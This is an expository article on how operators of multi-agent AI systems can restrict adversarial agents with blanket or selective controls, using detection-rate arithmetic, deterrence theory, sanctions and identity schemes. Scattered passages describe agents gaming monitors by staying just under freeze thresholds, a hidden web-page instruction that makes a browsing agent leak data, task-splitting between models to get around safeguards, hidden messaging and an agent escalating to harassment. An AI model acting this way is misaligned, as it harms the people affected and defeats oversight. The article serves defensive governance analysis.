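# Selective and blanket controls on honest and adversarial agents in multi-agent systems

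## What blanket and selective controls are

In a multi-agent system, several AI agents, programs that plan and act with little supervision, trade, work or compete with one another. The system's operator may be a company with its own fleet of agents, a marketplace or a web platform. When some agents cheat, collude or attack, the operator can use a *blanket control*, which restricts every agent regardless of what it has done, or a *selective control*, which aims to restrict mainly the offenders.

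Suppose ten agents in a marketplace sell data-cleaning jobs to one another. Each sells 20 jobs a week at $10 apiece. An honest job costs the seller $5 in computing, so an honest agent makes a profit of $100 a week. Nine of the agents are honest, but the tenth delivers junk for half of its jobs. Junk costs only $1 to make, so the cheat makes $140 a week, and its buyers lose the $100 they paid for ten useless files.

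Suppose the operator charges a flat fee of $1 on every sale. This is a blanket control because every agent, including the cheat, pays the same $20 a week. The fee takes a smaller share of the cheat's profit (14%) than of an honest agent's (20%). It also doesn't reduce the incentive to cheat, since junk still earns $4 more than honest work.

Now suppose the operator announces a fine of $30 for every junk file it can prove. In one week it proves four of the ten cases, and the cheat pays $120. The operator also mistakes an honest agent's file, garbled by a software bug, for junk, and that agent pays $30. The fine is a *conduct-triggered rule*, which applies to all agents but penalizes only those the operator observes breaking it. Like the flat fee, it is worded the same for every agent, but its effect is selective because the burden falls on only some of them.

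The operator could also expel suspects. Monitoring software scores each agent's trading pattern, and the operator removes the two agents with the worst scores, without proof that either cheated. One is the cheat, and the other is an honest agent that happens to trade at odd hours. This control is also selective, but its success depends on detection, which makes mistakes.

Even the flat fee could work selectively against a different offender. A spammer that makes 200 sales a week at a profit of 50 cents each would earn $100 before the fee and owe $200, so it would leave.

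Working systems combine blanket and selective controls. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) presents SWARM, a simulation framework with several such controls. Its transaction tax applies to every interaction. Its circuit breaker freezes agents whose harm score or number of violations crosses a threshold. Staking has both blanket and selective parts, since every agent must lock up a deposit but only violators forfeit part of it.

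SWARM can also charge each agent for the expected harm of its interactions. Each interaction has a label *p*, the estimated probability that it is beneficial, and the charge is ρ(1 − *p*)*h*, where *h* is the size of the harm and ρ is the share the agent must bear. In the simulation, *p* averages 0.742 for honest agents and 0.098 for adversarial ones. The average charge per interaction is therefore 0.902 ÷ 0.258, or about 3.5, times as large for adversarial agents, whatever *h* and ρ are. The same formula applies to every agent, so the operator doesn't have to identify which ones are adversarial. Honest agents are still charged something, because the signals used to estimate *p* never bring it all the way to 1.

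### Measuring who bears the cost

Four of the measures below are ordinary detection statistics, and the last two concern money. The calculations are for the expulsion, in which the operator removed the cheating agent and one honest agent for a week.

| Measure | Definition | In the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | share of adversarial agents that the control catches | 1 of 1 = 100% |
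| False-positive rate | share of honest agents that the control wrongly catches | 1 of 9 = 11% |
| Precision | share of the agents caught that are in fact adversarial | 1 of 2 = 50% |
| Base rate | share of adversarial agents in the population | 1 of 10 = 10% |
| Honest burden | value that honest agents lose because of the control | $100 in all; $100 ÷ 9 = $11.11 on average |
| Burden ratio | average adversarial agent's loss divided by average honest agent's loss | $140 ÷ $11.11 = 12.6 |

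Here, a single false positive results in both an 11% false-positive rate and 50% precision. A vendor of monitoring software would presumably quote the 11% because it makes the software look more accurate.

The figures change again when the tester counts actions instead of agents, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which was counted. The operator that issued fines looked at 200 sales, of which 10 were junk, a base rate of 5%. It proved that four of the 10 were junk (a true-positive rate of 40%) and wrongly issued a fine for one of the 190 honest sales (a false-positive rate of 0.5%), so its precision was 80%.

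The burden ratio puts the three controls on one scale, though it is not a standard measure. The flat fee's ratio is $20 ÷ $20 = 1, which indicates a blanket control. The fine's ratio is $120 ÷ $3.33 = 36. If honest agents lose nothing, the ratio is undefined, and the two losses have to be reported side by side.

A high burden ratio does not show that a control stopped much harm. If the fine were cut from $30 to one cent, the cheat would pay four cents and the average honest agent a ninth of a cent. The ratio would still be 36, but the cheat would keep selling junk. The ratio can also fall when a control succeeds. If the $30 fine persuades the cheat to stop cheating, the cheat forgoes $40 a week in extra profit, its buyers stop losing $100, and the ratio drops from 36 to 12.

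Honest burden is also a gross figure because it leaves out what honest agents gain when the cheating stops. The expulsion costs the nine honest agents $100 but also spares them $100 of junk, while the flat fee costs them $180 with no such saving.

### Honest, faulty, opportunistic and adversarial agents

An *honest agent* tries to follow the rules, though it may make mistakes. A *faulty agent* is an honest agent whose errors look like violations, such as the one that garbled a file. An *adversarial agent* tries to cause harm or make forbidden gains, either by its own policy or on someone's instructions.

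The *opportunistic agent* is harder to classify as honest or adversarial, because it follows the rules only while that is more profitable than cheating. With a 40% chance of proof, a $30 fine costs the seller an average of $12 per junk file, against $4 of extra profit. An opportunist that can work this out stops cheating, and counts as adversarial only until it stops. An agent that wants to wreck the market has no reason to care about the expected fine.

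These distinctions are older than language models. Parsons and Klein asked in 2004 how to build robust systems out of agents that might be "buggy, malicious, or just dumb". *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) sorted the machines in jointly run services into Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Altruistic machines follow the protocol, rational ones depart from it for their own benefit, and Byzantine ones may be broken, misconfigured or malicious. Grouping the last three together works for a service that only has to survive bad behaviour, but an operator that punishes agents needs to tell them apart.

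Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, tries to separate malfunctioning agents from attackers in a design for knowledge bases that agents write and review. The design treats random errors, such as malformed entries, duplicate submissions or erratic votes, as signs of malfunction, and a steady bias that tracks the quality of the material as a sign of attack. A malfunctioning agent goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue, but its record of violations does not grow. If nobody repairs it in time, it faces *graduated sanctions*, which start with a warning and increase with repeated or graver violations to rate limits, suspension and finally a ban.

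Johnson's simulation did not apply the sanctions, so this remains a proposal. An attacker could presumably get the milder treatment by adding noise to its misconduct. Johnson also concedes that a control based only on conduct misses a plausible fact that an agent invents in good faith, because the agent has followed every procedure.

An agent's label can also change over time. In the tests of *DART* (2026), a reputation system for teams of language-model agents, 3 of 22 agents turn malicious at round 30. Two of them corrupt only some of their tasks, 70% for one and 60% for the other. Expelling the three at round 29 would have punished agents with clean records. SWARM includes an adaptive adversary that behaves well after a freeze until its score recovers, then exploits others again, and a "threshold dancer" that keeps its score just on the safe side of the freeze limit.

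Honest agents can also become adversarial. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a browsing agent that reads a hidden instruction on a web page and begins leaking data, even though its owner and its legitimate task haven't changed.

"Adversarial" is therefore best read as describing how an agent behaves over some period of a run. Most simulations do not treat it this way. Aiersilan and Savitt, for example, give every agent a fixed type that the experimenter can see, and they list this as a limitation.

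### What a sanction can attach to

Each agent acts on behalf of a *principal*, which is a person or organisation. The operator can direct a sanction at an action, an agent instance, the model that the instance runs on, or the principal.

Cancelling a junk sale and refunding the buyer reverses the harm and leaves the seller in business. Suspending the seller is a sanction on an *agent instance*. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent instance as a model and its supporting software running for one user, with its own history, tools and memory. It adds that instances of one model may justify different treatment because they can have different users and behave differently.

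Suspension may contain an instance without changing its later behavior. Johnson notes that many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent sanctioned in one round may have no record of the sanction in the next. The system's access controls therefore have to enforce the restriction. Even then, the owner may be able to replace the suspended identity with a new one.

Controls with wider targets are harder to evade, but they also affect honest agents. If six of the ten marketplace agents, including the cheat, run on the same model, banning that model costs the cheat $140 and five honest agents $100 each. The average cost across the nine honest agents is $55.56, and the burden ratio falls to 2.5. The ban makes more sense when the fault lies in the model itself. *AgentCity* (2026), a governance design for economies of agents, treats a compromised model backend as a separate threat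 because it can corrupt every agent on that backend at once.

Sanctions on the principal are appealing because a principal outlasts its instances and has money and a legal name. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of agent identity in China, defines accountability as a reliable path, subject to due process, from an agent's action to a definite legal principal. Without that path, a victim can have a complete record of the wrong and still have nobody to sue. Chan and colleagues call the link between an agent and a legal person *identity binding*, and stress that the identity need not be public. An authorised party could hold the name until a legal case requires it.

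Often no such link exists because, according to Chocron and colleagues, the victim cannot see which account is behind the harm, and the company that hosts the model sees its accounts but not the harm. They propose planting a distinctive string, such as an invented reference number, where the agent will read it. The hosting company then searches its logs for that string within a narrow window of time to find the account. It can then warn the owner, or throttle, suspend or terminate the deployment. The method does not work on agents whose models run entirely on their owners' machines. As of late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged identity schemes for agents too new to tell whether they would work at scale.

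Finding an agent's principal does not settle how to respond. In one of Chocron and colleagues' examples, a customer-retention agent told to reduce cancellations discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. The owner never wanted that, so a warning may be enough, but a swindler who deploys an agent to court hundreds of victims will ignore the warning. *Governance by Design* (2026) argues more generally that accountability through the principal assumes an honest principal, and that an offending principal can use the supposed safeguard as the route of attack.

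Sometimes the principal is the only sensible target for a control, because the wrongdoing isn't visible in any one agent's behavior. In a 2024 experiment, Jones and colleagues split malicious tasks between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. In one test on writing vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the two together succeeded 43% of the time. The capable model did only work that looked acceptable by itself, and whoever divided the task had the malicious intent.

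### Why the question arose for AI agents

A firm that owns every robot in its warehouse can repair or switch off a bad one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, explains why this won't work for the populations of agents now forming. These agents meet in open settings and serve many principals with different aims. They can deceive and hide what they are doing, so an outsider cannot tell what policies they follow. Their deployers can create and destroy them with little effort, and one trained system can run as millions of copies. The report argues that cooperation nevertheless often depends on detecting adversarial actions and then avoiding or sanctioning them. It doubts that detection will keep up, citing agents that hide messages inside innocent text. The law offers limited help because it is often unclear who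 would be liable for harm caused by even a single agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which follows a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, still describes current governance frameworks as unequipped for risks that arise between systems run by different actors. Current research on remedies includes NYU Shanghai's *The Good, the Bad, and the Undecided*, a project on reputation systems and peer reporting against abusive agents.

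Hammond and colleagues also describe failures that no selective control could address. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, and trading programs that react to one another can amplify a fall in prices even if none of them breaks a rule. Because there is no offender to single out, Hammond and colleagues suggest mostly blanket measures for unstable systems: enforced pauses when the system's behaviour crosses a threshold, limits on how many agents may interact, and charges similar to congestion pricing.

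## When a targeted control does less damage than a uniform one

Even when some agents are adversarial, an operator using a selective control has to distinguish them from a much larger number of honest agents. Suppose the marketplace grows to 1,000 agents, of which 50 are adversarial. The operator's monitoring software flags 90% of the adversarial agents (the true-positive rate) and 5% of the honest ones (the false-positive rate). These rates are illustrative, and a real operator would have to measure its own.

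If the operator expels every flagged agent, it removes 45 adversarial agents and about 48 honest ones. Precision is therefore about 49%, so an expelled agent is slightly more likely to be honest than adversarial. Precision is this low even though the software clears 95% of honest agents, because honest agents outnumber adversarial ones 19 to 1.

Precision equals *aT* ÷ (*aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*), where *a* is the base rate, *T* the true-positive rate and *F* the false-positive rate. The same software would have a precision of 95% if half of the agents were adversarial, but less than 2% if one in 1,000 were. People who ignore the base rate and mistake the software's accuracy for the probability that a flagged agent is adversarial commit the *base-rate fallacy*.

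The same problem arises in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson argued that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector, because attacks are so rare in the traffic it examines. An earlier version, Axelsson (1999), put the required false-alarm rate at about 1 in 100,000 and suggested that this might be unattainable. An operator that scores single actions instead of whole agents faces the same difficulty. If one action in 100,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 90% of attacks must keep its false-positive rate below 0.9 in 100,000 for most of its alarms to be genuine.

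One remedy is to wait for a second flag before expelling an agent. If the two flags are independent, the operator expels 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the adversarial agents, or about 41, and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the honest ones, or about 2. Precision rises to 94%.

Independence here means that an honest agent with one flag is no likelier than any other honest agent to get another. This is often unrealistic, because an honest agent that trades at odd hours this week will probably do so next week, and the software will flag it both times. If half of the honest agents with one flag get a second, the operator expels about 24 honest agents and precision is only 63%, so more than two-thirds of the gain is lost. If all of them get a second flag, precision falls to 46%. This is worse than with a single flag, because the operator expels just as many honest agents and slightly fewer adversarial ones. A second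 check is more useful when it relies on different evidence, such as the contents of the delivered files.

### The break-even point

Expulsion can be a reasonable choice even when its precision is low, depending on how much harm the missed offenders do, how much honest agents lose, and what the alternatives are.

Let *h* be the harm that each adversarial agent does if nobody stops it, and *v* the value that each honest agent produces. A blanket control stops a share *B* of the harm and destroys a share *K* of the honest value. A selective control removes a share *T* of the adversarial agents and a share *F* of the honest ones. The average loss per agent, counting both the remaining harm and the lost honest value, is:

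- under the blanket control, (1 − *B*)*ah* + *K*(1 − *a*)*v*
- under the selective control, (1 − *T*)*ah* + *F*(1 − *a*)*v*

The blanket control is better when the extra harm it stops, (*B* − *T*)*ah*, exceeds the extra honest value it destroys, (*K* − *F*)(1 − *a*)*v*. If *B* is greater than *T* and *K* is greater than *F*, this condition becomes:

*h*/*v* > ((1 − *a*)/*a*) × (*K* − *F*)/(*B* − *T*)

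The most drastic blanket control is a total pause, which AI developers have sometimes imposed on their own systems after incidents. It stops all the harm and all the honest work, so *B* = *K* = 1. With the numbers above, the threshold is 19 × 0.95 ÷ 0.1, or about 180.

In the marketplace, an honest agent earns $100 a week. A week's pause costs the 950 honest agents $95,000, while expelling the flagged agents costs the honest ones among them $4,750. The pause therefore costs honest agents $90,250 more, but it also stops the five adversarial agents that the software missed. Each of those five would have to do more than $18,050 of harm a week to justify the pause. If half of the agents were adversarial, the threshold would be only $950 each, or 9.5 times an honest agent's weekly earnings, because fewer honest agents would lose income and the pause would stop more missed adversarial agents.

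Some blanket controls are worse than the expulsion at any level of harm. A speed limit that halves the harm and costs honest agents a fifth of their income prevents less harm than the expulsion and costs them more.

The same method can rank all the options so far, including doing nothing.

| Control | Adversarial agents left | Honest agents' weekly loss | Best choice when each adversarial agent's weekly harm is |
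|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | $0 | below $6 |
| Expulsion after two independent flags | 9.5 | $238 | $6 to about $1,000 |
| Expulsion after one flag | 5 | $4,750 | about $1,000 to $18,050 |
| Total pause | 0 | $95,000 | above $18,050 |

Over a wide range of harms, the rule with 49% precision is better than the rule with 94% precision, because the more precise rule lets more offenders through. An operator that considered only precision would pick the worse rule in that range.

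### Rare, urgent and irreversible harm

The rarer the offenders, the more harm each must threaten before a pause is worthwhile. If one agent in a million is adversarial, the threshold is about 9.5 million times *v*, or $950 million in the marketplace. A pause could still make sense if that one agent might cause a disaster. But nobody can measure a base rate that low well, and an estimate ten times too high makes the threshold about ten times too low.

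When the possible harm is very large, missed offenders matter far more than false positives. Raising the true-positive rate from 90% to 99% lifts the threshold for a pause from about 180 to 1,805, while eliminating false positives instead lifts it only to 190.

Urgency can favour a blanket control because a pause may be short. A profit of $100 a week is about 60 cents an hour, so an hour's pause costs the honest agents about $565, much less than the $4,750 cost of a week's expulsions. The pause also stops every adversarial agent while it lasts. If the operator can use the hour to close the security hole that the attackers are exploiting, the pause is better in both cost and harm prevented. Otherwise, the pause only postpones the harm, and its cost grows with every extension.

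Irreversible acts also strengthen the case for a pause, because expulsion prevents only future harm. If the software typically flags an offender after half the harm is done, expelling 90% of offenders prevents only 45% of the harm, and the threshold for a pause falls from 180 to 33. If the harm comes from a single act, such as publishing stolen passwords, flagging the offender afterwards prevents none of it, and the threshold falls to 18.

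The very simple model behind these figures assumes that all offenders are equally harmful, although those that evade detection may be the most skilled and do the most damage. It also adds up harm agent by agent, which doesn't suit a colluding group that needs only one surviving member, or a supply chain in which expelling one honest agent halts ten others. The model also omits the costs of monitoring and appeals.

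The model's most serious omission is that agents never change their behaviour in response to the control. In reality, the threat of expulsion might lead some opportunists to reform, and the risk of being expelled by mistake might lead some honest agents to leave. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, criticises models that assign a fixed loss to each kind of error, because the harm an error does depends on how people respond to the rule.

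### How mistaken punishment weakens deterrence

In 1986 the economist Ivan Png modelled how judicial errors affect a person's decision to break the law. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) presents his result in a simple form. An offence brings a gain *g*, and the fine is *f*. The court acquits a guilty person with probability ε₂ and punishes an innocent one with probability ε₁. An offender expects to pay (1 − ε₂)*f*, while a law-abiding person expects to pay ε₁*f*. Someone who cares only about the average outcome obeys the law if *g* is less than (1 − ε₁ − ε₂)*f*.

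Each error reduces deterrence by the same amount. Acquitting the guilty makes crime cheaper, and punishing the innocent makes honesty less rewarding.

For a marketplace operator, 1 − ε₂ is the true-positive rate *T* and ε₁ is the false-positive rate *F*, so a fine *f* has a deterrent effect of (*T* − *F*)*f*. In the earlier example, the fine for a junk file was $30, the operator could prove 40% of cases, and a seller made an extra $4 on junk. If the operator wrongly fines 0.5% of honest files, switching to junk adds $11.85 per file to a seller's expected fines, which is more than the $4 gain, so cheating doesn't pay. If it wrongly fines 30% of honest files, switching adds only $3 and cheating pays again, even though the operator catches the same share of cheats. With a flat fee, *T* and *F* are equal, which is why the fee did nothing to discourage junk.

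The two errors are no longer equally damaging if people dislike risk. An innocent person who is fined starts out poorer than an offender who has kept the gain, so the same fine hurts the innocent person more. Rizzolli and Stanca tested this in two laboratory experiments in which participants chose whether to steal from others under different error probabilities. Both errors increased theft, but wrongful punishment increased it more. The difference disappeared when the experimenters held the expected utility gain from stealing constant, so participants did not seem to have any further aversion to unjust punishment. Software agents may not share people's attitude to risk, so the equal-damage result is the safer starting point for them.

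Lando (2004) objected in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* that Png's reasoning applies only to some mistakes. A speed camera can misjudge a car's speed, which is a mistake about the act, or the police can misread a number plate, which is a mistake about identity. A driver who slows down avoids a deserved fine but can still receive a fine meant for somebody else. That risk is the same whether or not the driver speeds, so it does not directly affect the decision to speed.

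By this argument, mistaking a garbled file for junk weakens deterrence, but fining one agent for another's junk mostly does not. Lando accepts that punishing the wrong person can weaken deterrence indirectly, for example when investigators close the case after the conviction, but he estimates that such effects are usually small. He makes an exception for offenders who frame someone else, which could matter in systems where agents report one another.

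He also points out that people can respond to the risk of error by being extra careful. A driver who distrusts the camera may drive well below the limit. An honest seller might likewise check each file three times, which reduces false positives but uses computing that the break-even formula doesn't count.

### How much proof to require

Honest agents may also give up an activity altogether. Png noted that the risk of a mistaken penalty acts like a tax on taking part, and Kaplow later made this *chilling* effect central to deciding how much evidence a penalty should require. His examples include shops that avoid promotional pricing for fear of competition law, and doctors who turn away high-risk patients for fear of malpractice suits.

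In Kaplow's model, some people can commit a harmful act and others can do something harmless and useful. An authority examines a fraction of both kinds of act and imposes a sanction when the evidence is strong enough. Requiring weaker evidence deters more harmful acts but also penalizes more harmless ones, so some people stop doing them. The best standard of evidence is the one at which the gain from deterring slightly more harm equals the loss from discouraging slightly more useful activity.

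Greater harm therefore justifies a lower standard of proof, and more frequent opportunities for useful activity justify a higher one. The number of people on each side who are close to changing their minds also matters. In the marketplace, a 0.5% chance of a mistaken $30 fine costs an honest seller 15 cents a file, which few sellers with a $5 profit would notice. A 10% chance costs $3 a file, and every honest seller who makes less than that per file leaves.

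Courts commonly use a fixed probability of guilt instead, such as the "more likely than not" standard in American civil cases. Kaplow objects that a fixed probability does not depend on how harmful the act is, so it would match the best standard only by chance. In *Burden of Proof* (2012), he suggests that 50% appeals largely because no other number between 0 and 100 is obvious. He compares the rule to a doctor's operating whenever a disease is more likely than not, without asking what the operation would achieve or do to a healthy patient.

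Kaplow considers the medical comparison fairly close for legal rules that regulate future conduct, and less so for penalties meant to deter. Expulsion is mostly like the rules that regulate future conduct, because its immediate purpose is to prevent what the agent would do next. The operator should expel an agent if its probability of being adversarial exceeds *v* ÷ (*h* + *v*). If an adversarial agent does $5,000 of harm a week, this cutoff is about 2%, well below the 49% probability after one flag. The cutoff also explains when a total pause is justified, because an agent that the software has not flagged still has a 0.55% chance of being adversarial, and this exceeds the cutoff once the harm is more than $18,050 a week.

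Fines need the deterrence analysis instead, and the best standard of proof depends on how the operator finds its cases. Kaplow's *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* distinguishes monitoring, investigations that start from an observed harm, and random audits. Investigations have an advantage over the other two because when deterrence works, there are fewer harms to investigate and so fewer innocent suspects.

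The type of penalty also matters. A fine moves money from the agent to the operator, but expelling a wrongly accused agent loses the work it would have done. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) argue that the cost of punishment is enough to justify guarding more against wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals, without assuming that wrongful convictions are morally worse. On that argument, an operator should usually require more evidence to expel an agent than to fine it.

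Kaplow also finds that the risk of chilling can be a reason for very heavy penalties, because they allow a stricter standard of proof. A $300 fine imposed in 4% of cases has the same expected cost to a cheat as a $30 fine imposed in 40%, and an operator that acts only on its strongest evidence should make fewer mistakes. This works only if the offender can pay $300, and an honest agent fined by mistake loses $300 instead of $30.

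### Starting with a light penalty

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared irrigation systems, fisheries and other resources for generations. The users typically chose monitors who were accountable to them, and imposed graduated sanctions that depended on the seriousness and context of the offence. The first penalty was often too small to outweigh the profit from breaking the rule. Ostrom saw it mainly as a way to let the offender know that others had noticed, and everyone else know that someone was checking. A person who had made an honest mistake could then correct it without losing the group's trust. Repeat offenders faced increasing penalties and might eventually have to leave.

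An operator can use the same ladder to gather evidence before it imposes a heavy penalty. In the example with 1,000 agents, the odds that a given agent is adversarial start at 1 to 19, and each independent flag multiplies them by *T*/*F*, or 18. The probability that the agent is adversarial is 49% after one flag, 94% after two and 99.7% after three. The operator could warn the agent after the first flag, limit its sales after the second and expel it after the third. Over three rounds of checks, the operator would expel about 36 of the 50 adversarial agents, with about a one-in-nine chance of expelling at least one honest agent.

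However, flags have to expire. With weekly checks and a 5% false-positive rate, nearly half of the honest agents would otherwise receive three flags within a year.

Recurring errors are a problem here too, but a warning can help uncover them if it reaches the agent's owner as well as the agent. An owner who learns that an agent is garbling files can fix the bug, and the flags should then stop. If the flags continue after the owner has had a chance to act, that is better evidence of bad intent than a second reading from the same software.

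Waiting for more flags before acting against an agent gives offenders more time to do harm. At a 90% detection rate per round, an adversarial agent lasts 3.3 rounds on average under a three-flag rule, compared with 1.1 under a one-flag rule. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives the best length of time to wait after an alarm before acting on it, along with a simpler approximation for practical use. In simulations, the approximation outperformed common alternatives, including rules that act after a fixed number of alarms.

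Ostrom's findings may not carry over to AI agents. The communities she studied had clear boundaries and members who expected to deal with one another for years and had often made the rules themselves. Ostrom warned that mild enforcement by outsiders can be worse than none, because it discourages people from developing their own norms while leaving the risk of getting caught low enough to tempt some to cheat. A marketplace operator that sends automated warnings to strangers' agents is more like one of those outsiders than like a monitor chosen by a village.

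A more basic objection is that escalating penalties come too late when an agent's first offence is serious. An agent can empty a bank account before the operator sends a warning. The operator can expel agents immediately for serious offences, but this also happens after the loss.

For such acts, the operator needs a control that applies beforehand, and can keep the cost down by restricting the dangerous action instead of the agents. Suppose a person must approve every transfer above $10,000, and this prevents 95% of the harm and costs honest agents 1% of their income. This is a blanket control with *B* = 0.95 and *K* = 0.01. It stops more harm than the one-flag expulsion and costs honest agents less, whatever the values of *h* and *v*.

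## Identity, deposits and self-selection in theory

Warnings, fines and expulsions work only if the operator can recognise an agent that comes back. Returning under a new name to escape a bad record is known as *whitewashing*. In a *Sybil attack*, one party uses many names at once. Economists and computer scientists studied both problems long before there were AI agents, mostly in online communities and file-sharing networks.

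### Why honest newcomers pay when names are free

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models an online community as a repeated game. In each round, members meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two defectors get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other loses 1. After each round, a share α of the members leaves for good and the same number of new members arrives. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but nobody can tell whether a new name belongs to a new person.

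If members cannot change their names, a mild rule is enough to keep them honest. Under this rule, each member cooperates with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. A defector gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round, so defecting lowers a member's expected score as long as members are likely enough to stay.

When new names are free, a defector can escape the penalty by returning as a newcomer. The community could respond with collective punishment, in which everybody defects forever after the first defection. In theory this sustains full cooperation, but one malicious member, or one honest member who defects by mistake, would end cooperation permanently.

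The more robust solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established member, the newcomer cooperates and the established member sometimes defects. Anyone who cheats and then changes names has to go through this again. In a large community where mistakes are rare, the established members must defect against newcomers in a share of rounds equal to

1 ÷ ((1 − α)(2 − α))

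The term 1 − α is the chance that a cheat is still present in the next round, and 2 − α is the average number of points it then loses by being a newcomer. If a tenth of the members leave each round (α = 0.1), newcomers pay dues in about 58% of rounds. The average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), which is about 0.95 at this turnover rate, compared with 1 under full cooperation.

Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large community where mistakes happen, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than one that transfers points from newcomers to established members. An established name has to be worth more than a new one, or members would cheat and start again under a new name. The transfer creates that difference and wastes the least. A trial period with low stakes wastes more, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up. The community could also spare newcomers whenever the previous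 round passed without a defection, but in a large community somebody defects by mistake in almost every round, so newcomers would rarely be spared.

Dues take several forms in practice. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, and new sellers might have to accept lower prices. When people traded game cards online, the person without a reputation had to send a card first.

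The same logic applies to the marketplace with 1,000 agents. Suppose the operator runs its monitoring software (90% true positives, 5% false positives) every week and expels the agents it flags, but they can re-register at once. A cheat makes $40 a week more than an honest agent, so a new name must cost at least $40 ÷ (0.9 − 0.05), or about $47, to make cheating unprofitable. The operator cannot tell a returning cheat from an honest newcomer, so it has to charge both, which turns part of the selective control into a blanket charge on newcomers.

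This charge becomes more selective over time. Over 50 weeks, a persistent cheat would buy about 45 names and an honest agent about 3.5, including replacements after mistaken expulsions, which gives a burden ratio of about 13. The ratio stays at 1 for an agent that its owner creates for one job and then deletes, because the agent pays the full charge and leaves before its good record is worth anything. In Friedman and Resnick's model, the cost of dues also rises with turnover, from 0.5% of the total value when 1% of members leave each round to 14% when 25% leave.

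They preferred a different remedy, the *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*. A trusted body certifies one pseudonym per person for a given community, and members refuse to cooperate with anyone who lacks a certificate. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the body certify a person's pseudonym without learning what it is. It works like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. Under this scheme, people can't escape a bad record by changing pseudonyms, and newcomers no longer owe dues.

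For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the principal, since one company may have good reason to run hundreds of agents. Signed agent identities, which some websites already check, aren't enough on their own because one owner can hold many signing keys. Under Friedman and Resnick's scheme, a person can also get extra certificates by borrowing other people's identities. The wider the community a certificate covers, the more it links activities that its holder may want to keep separate.

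### Many identities at once

If the operator asks three agents to check whether a delivered file is junk, and the seller secretly runs all three, the check is worthless. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examined whether a network can prevent this without a central authority that verifies identities.

Without such an authority, two strangers can prove directly that they are different parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone. For example, the network could give each of them a computational puzzle to solve within a short time limit. It could also ask each to store a large block of random data and then demand excerpts from it. Douceur found four weaknesses in this approach:

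- An attacker with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants, because the test has to be easy enough for the weakest one.
- If the tests are not simultaneous, a single attacker can take them one after another under as many names as it likes.
- If existing members can vouch for new ones and a newcomer needs 50 vouchers, 50 colluding attackers can vouch for an unlimited number of fakes.
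- If 1,000 honest members run their tests at different times and 50 vouchers are enough, even the weakest attacker can obtain 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 identities.

He concluded that a large network cannot realistically prevent Sybil attacks on its own. Many systems that seem to work without an authority depend on one, such as the organisation that allocates internet addresses. Resource tests have another drawback for AI agents, since attackers can rent computing power that a small honest business may struggle to afford.

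Registration figures are therefore a poor guide to the number of independent participants. *Governance by Design* cites a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook had more than 770,000 registered agents, about 12% of which were active during the period studied. These figures don't show how many owners the agents had.

Some networks try to limit the damage with reputation scores based on who has worked for whom. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no *symmetric* score can resist Sybil attacks. The computer scientist Jonathan Traupman explains that a score is symmetric if it stays the same when participants swap names, and so depends only on the pattern of connections. An attacker can exploit this by copying the whole network with fake identities. The fake counterpart of the most respected member then has the same pattern of connections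 as the original, and therefore the same score.

Asymmetric scores start from a particular observer or trusted member. One such score treats past work as a network of pipes and measures how much could flow from the observer to the agent being scored. Flow can reach an attacker's fake identities only through the attacker, so none of them can receive more than the attacker does.

Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that this still leaves room for abuse. Suppose an attacker does 10 hours of real work and creates 100 fake agents, each of which claims to have done 10 hours of work for the attacker. No fake scores higher than 10, but together they score 1,000. If other agents do favours for anyone with a score of 10, the attacker can collect 100 times as many favours. Stannat and colleagues therefore consider the ratio of the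 fakes' total score to the score that the attacker's real work would earn. They look for scoring rules that keep this ratio finite however many fakes the attacker creates, so that an attacker who wants unlimited work from others has to contribute unlimited work too. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, likewise try to limit what Sybils can gain instead of keeping them out.

These scores also disadvantage honest newcomers. An agent with no connection to the observer's network scores zero, however honest it is, until a member of that network risks dealing with it.

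### Screening and the size of a deposit

An operator that cannot identify cheats may still be able to offer terms that only honest agents find attractive. Economists call this *screening*. In 1976 Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz analysed it in insurance, where the insurer cannot see which customers are high-risk. Suppose the insurer offers full cover at a high price and a cheaper policy under which customers pay a large part of any loss themselves. Low-risk customers choose the cheaper policy because they rarely have a loss, and high-risk customers choose full cover. This separation puts low-risk customers at a disadvantage, because they would prefer full cover at a price that reflected their low risk. The insurer can't offer them that without attracting high-risk customers as well.

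A refundable deposit can sort agents in the same way. An agent that expects to follow the rules will probably get its money back, while one that plans to cheat will probably lose it.

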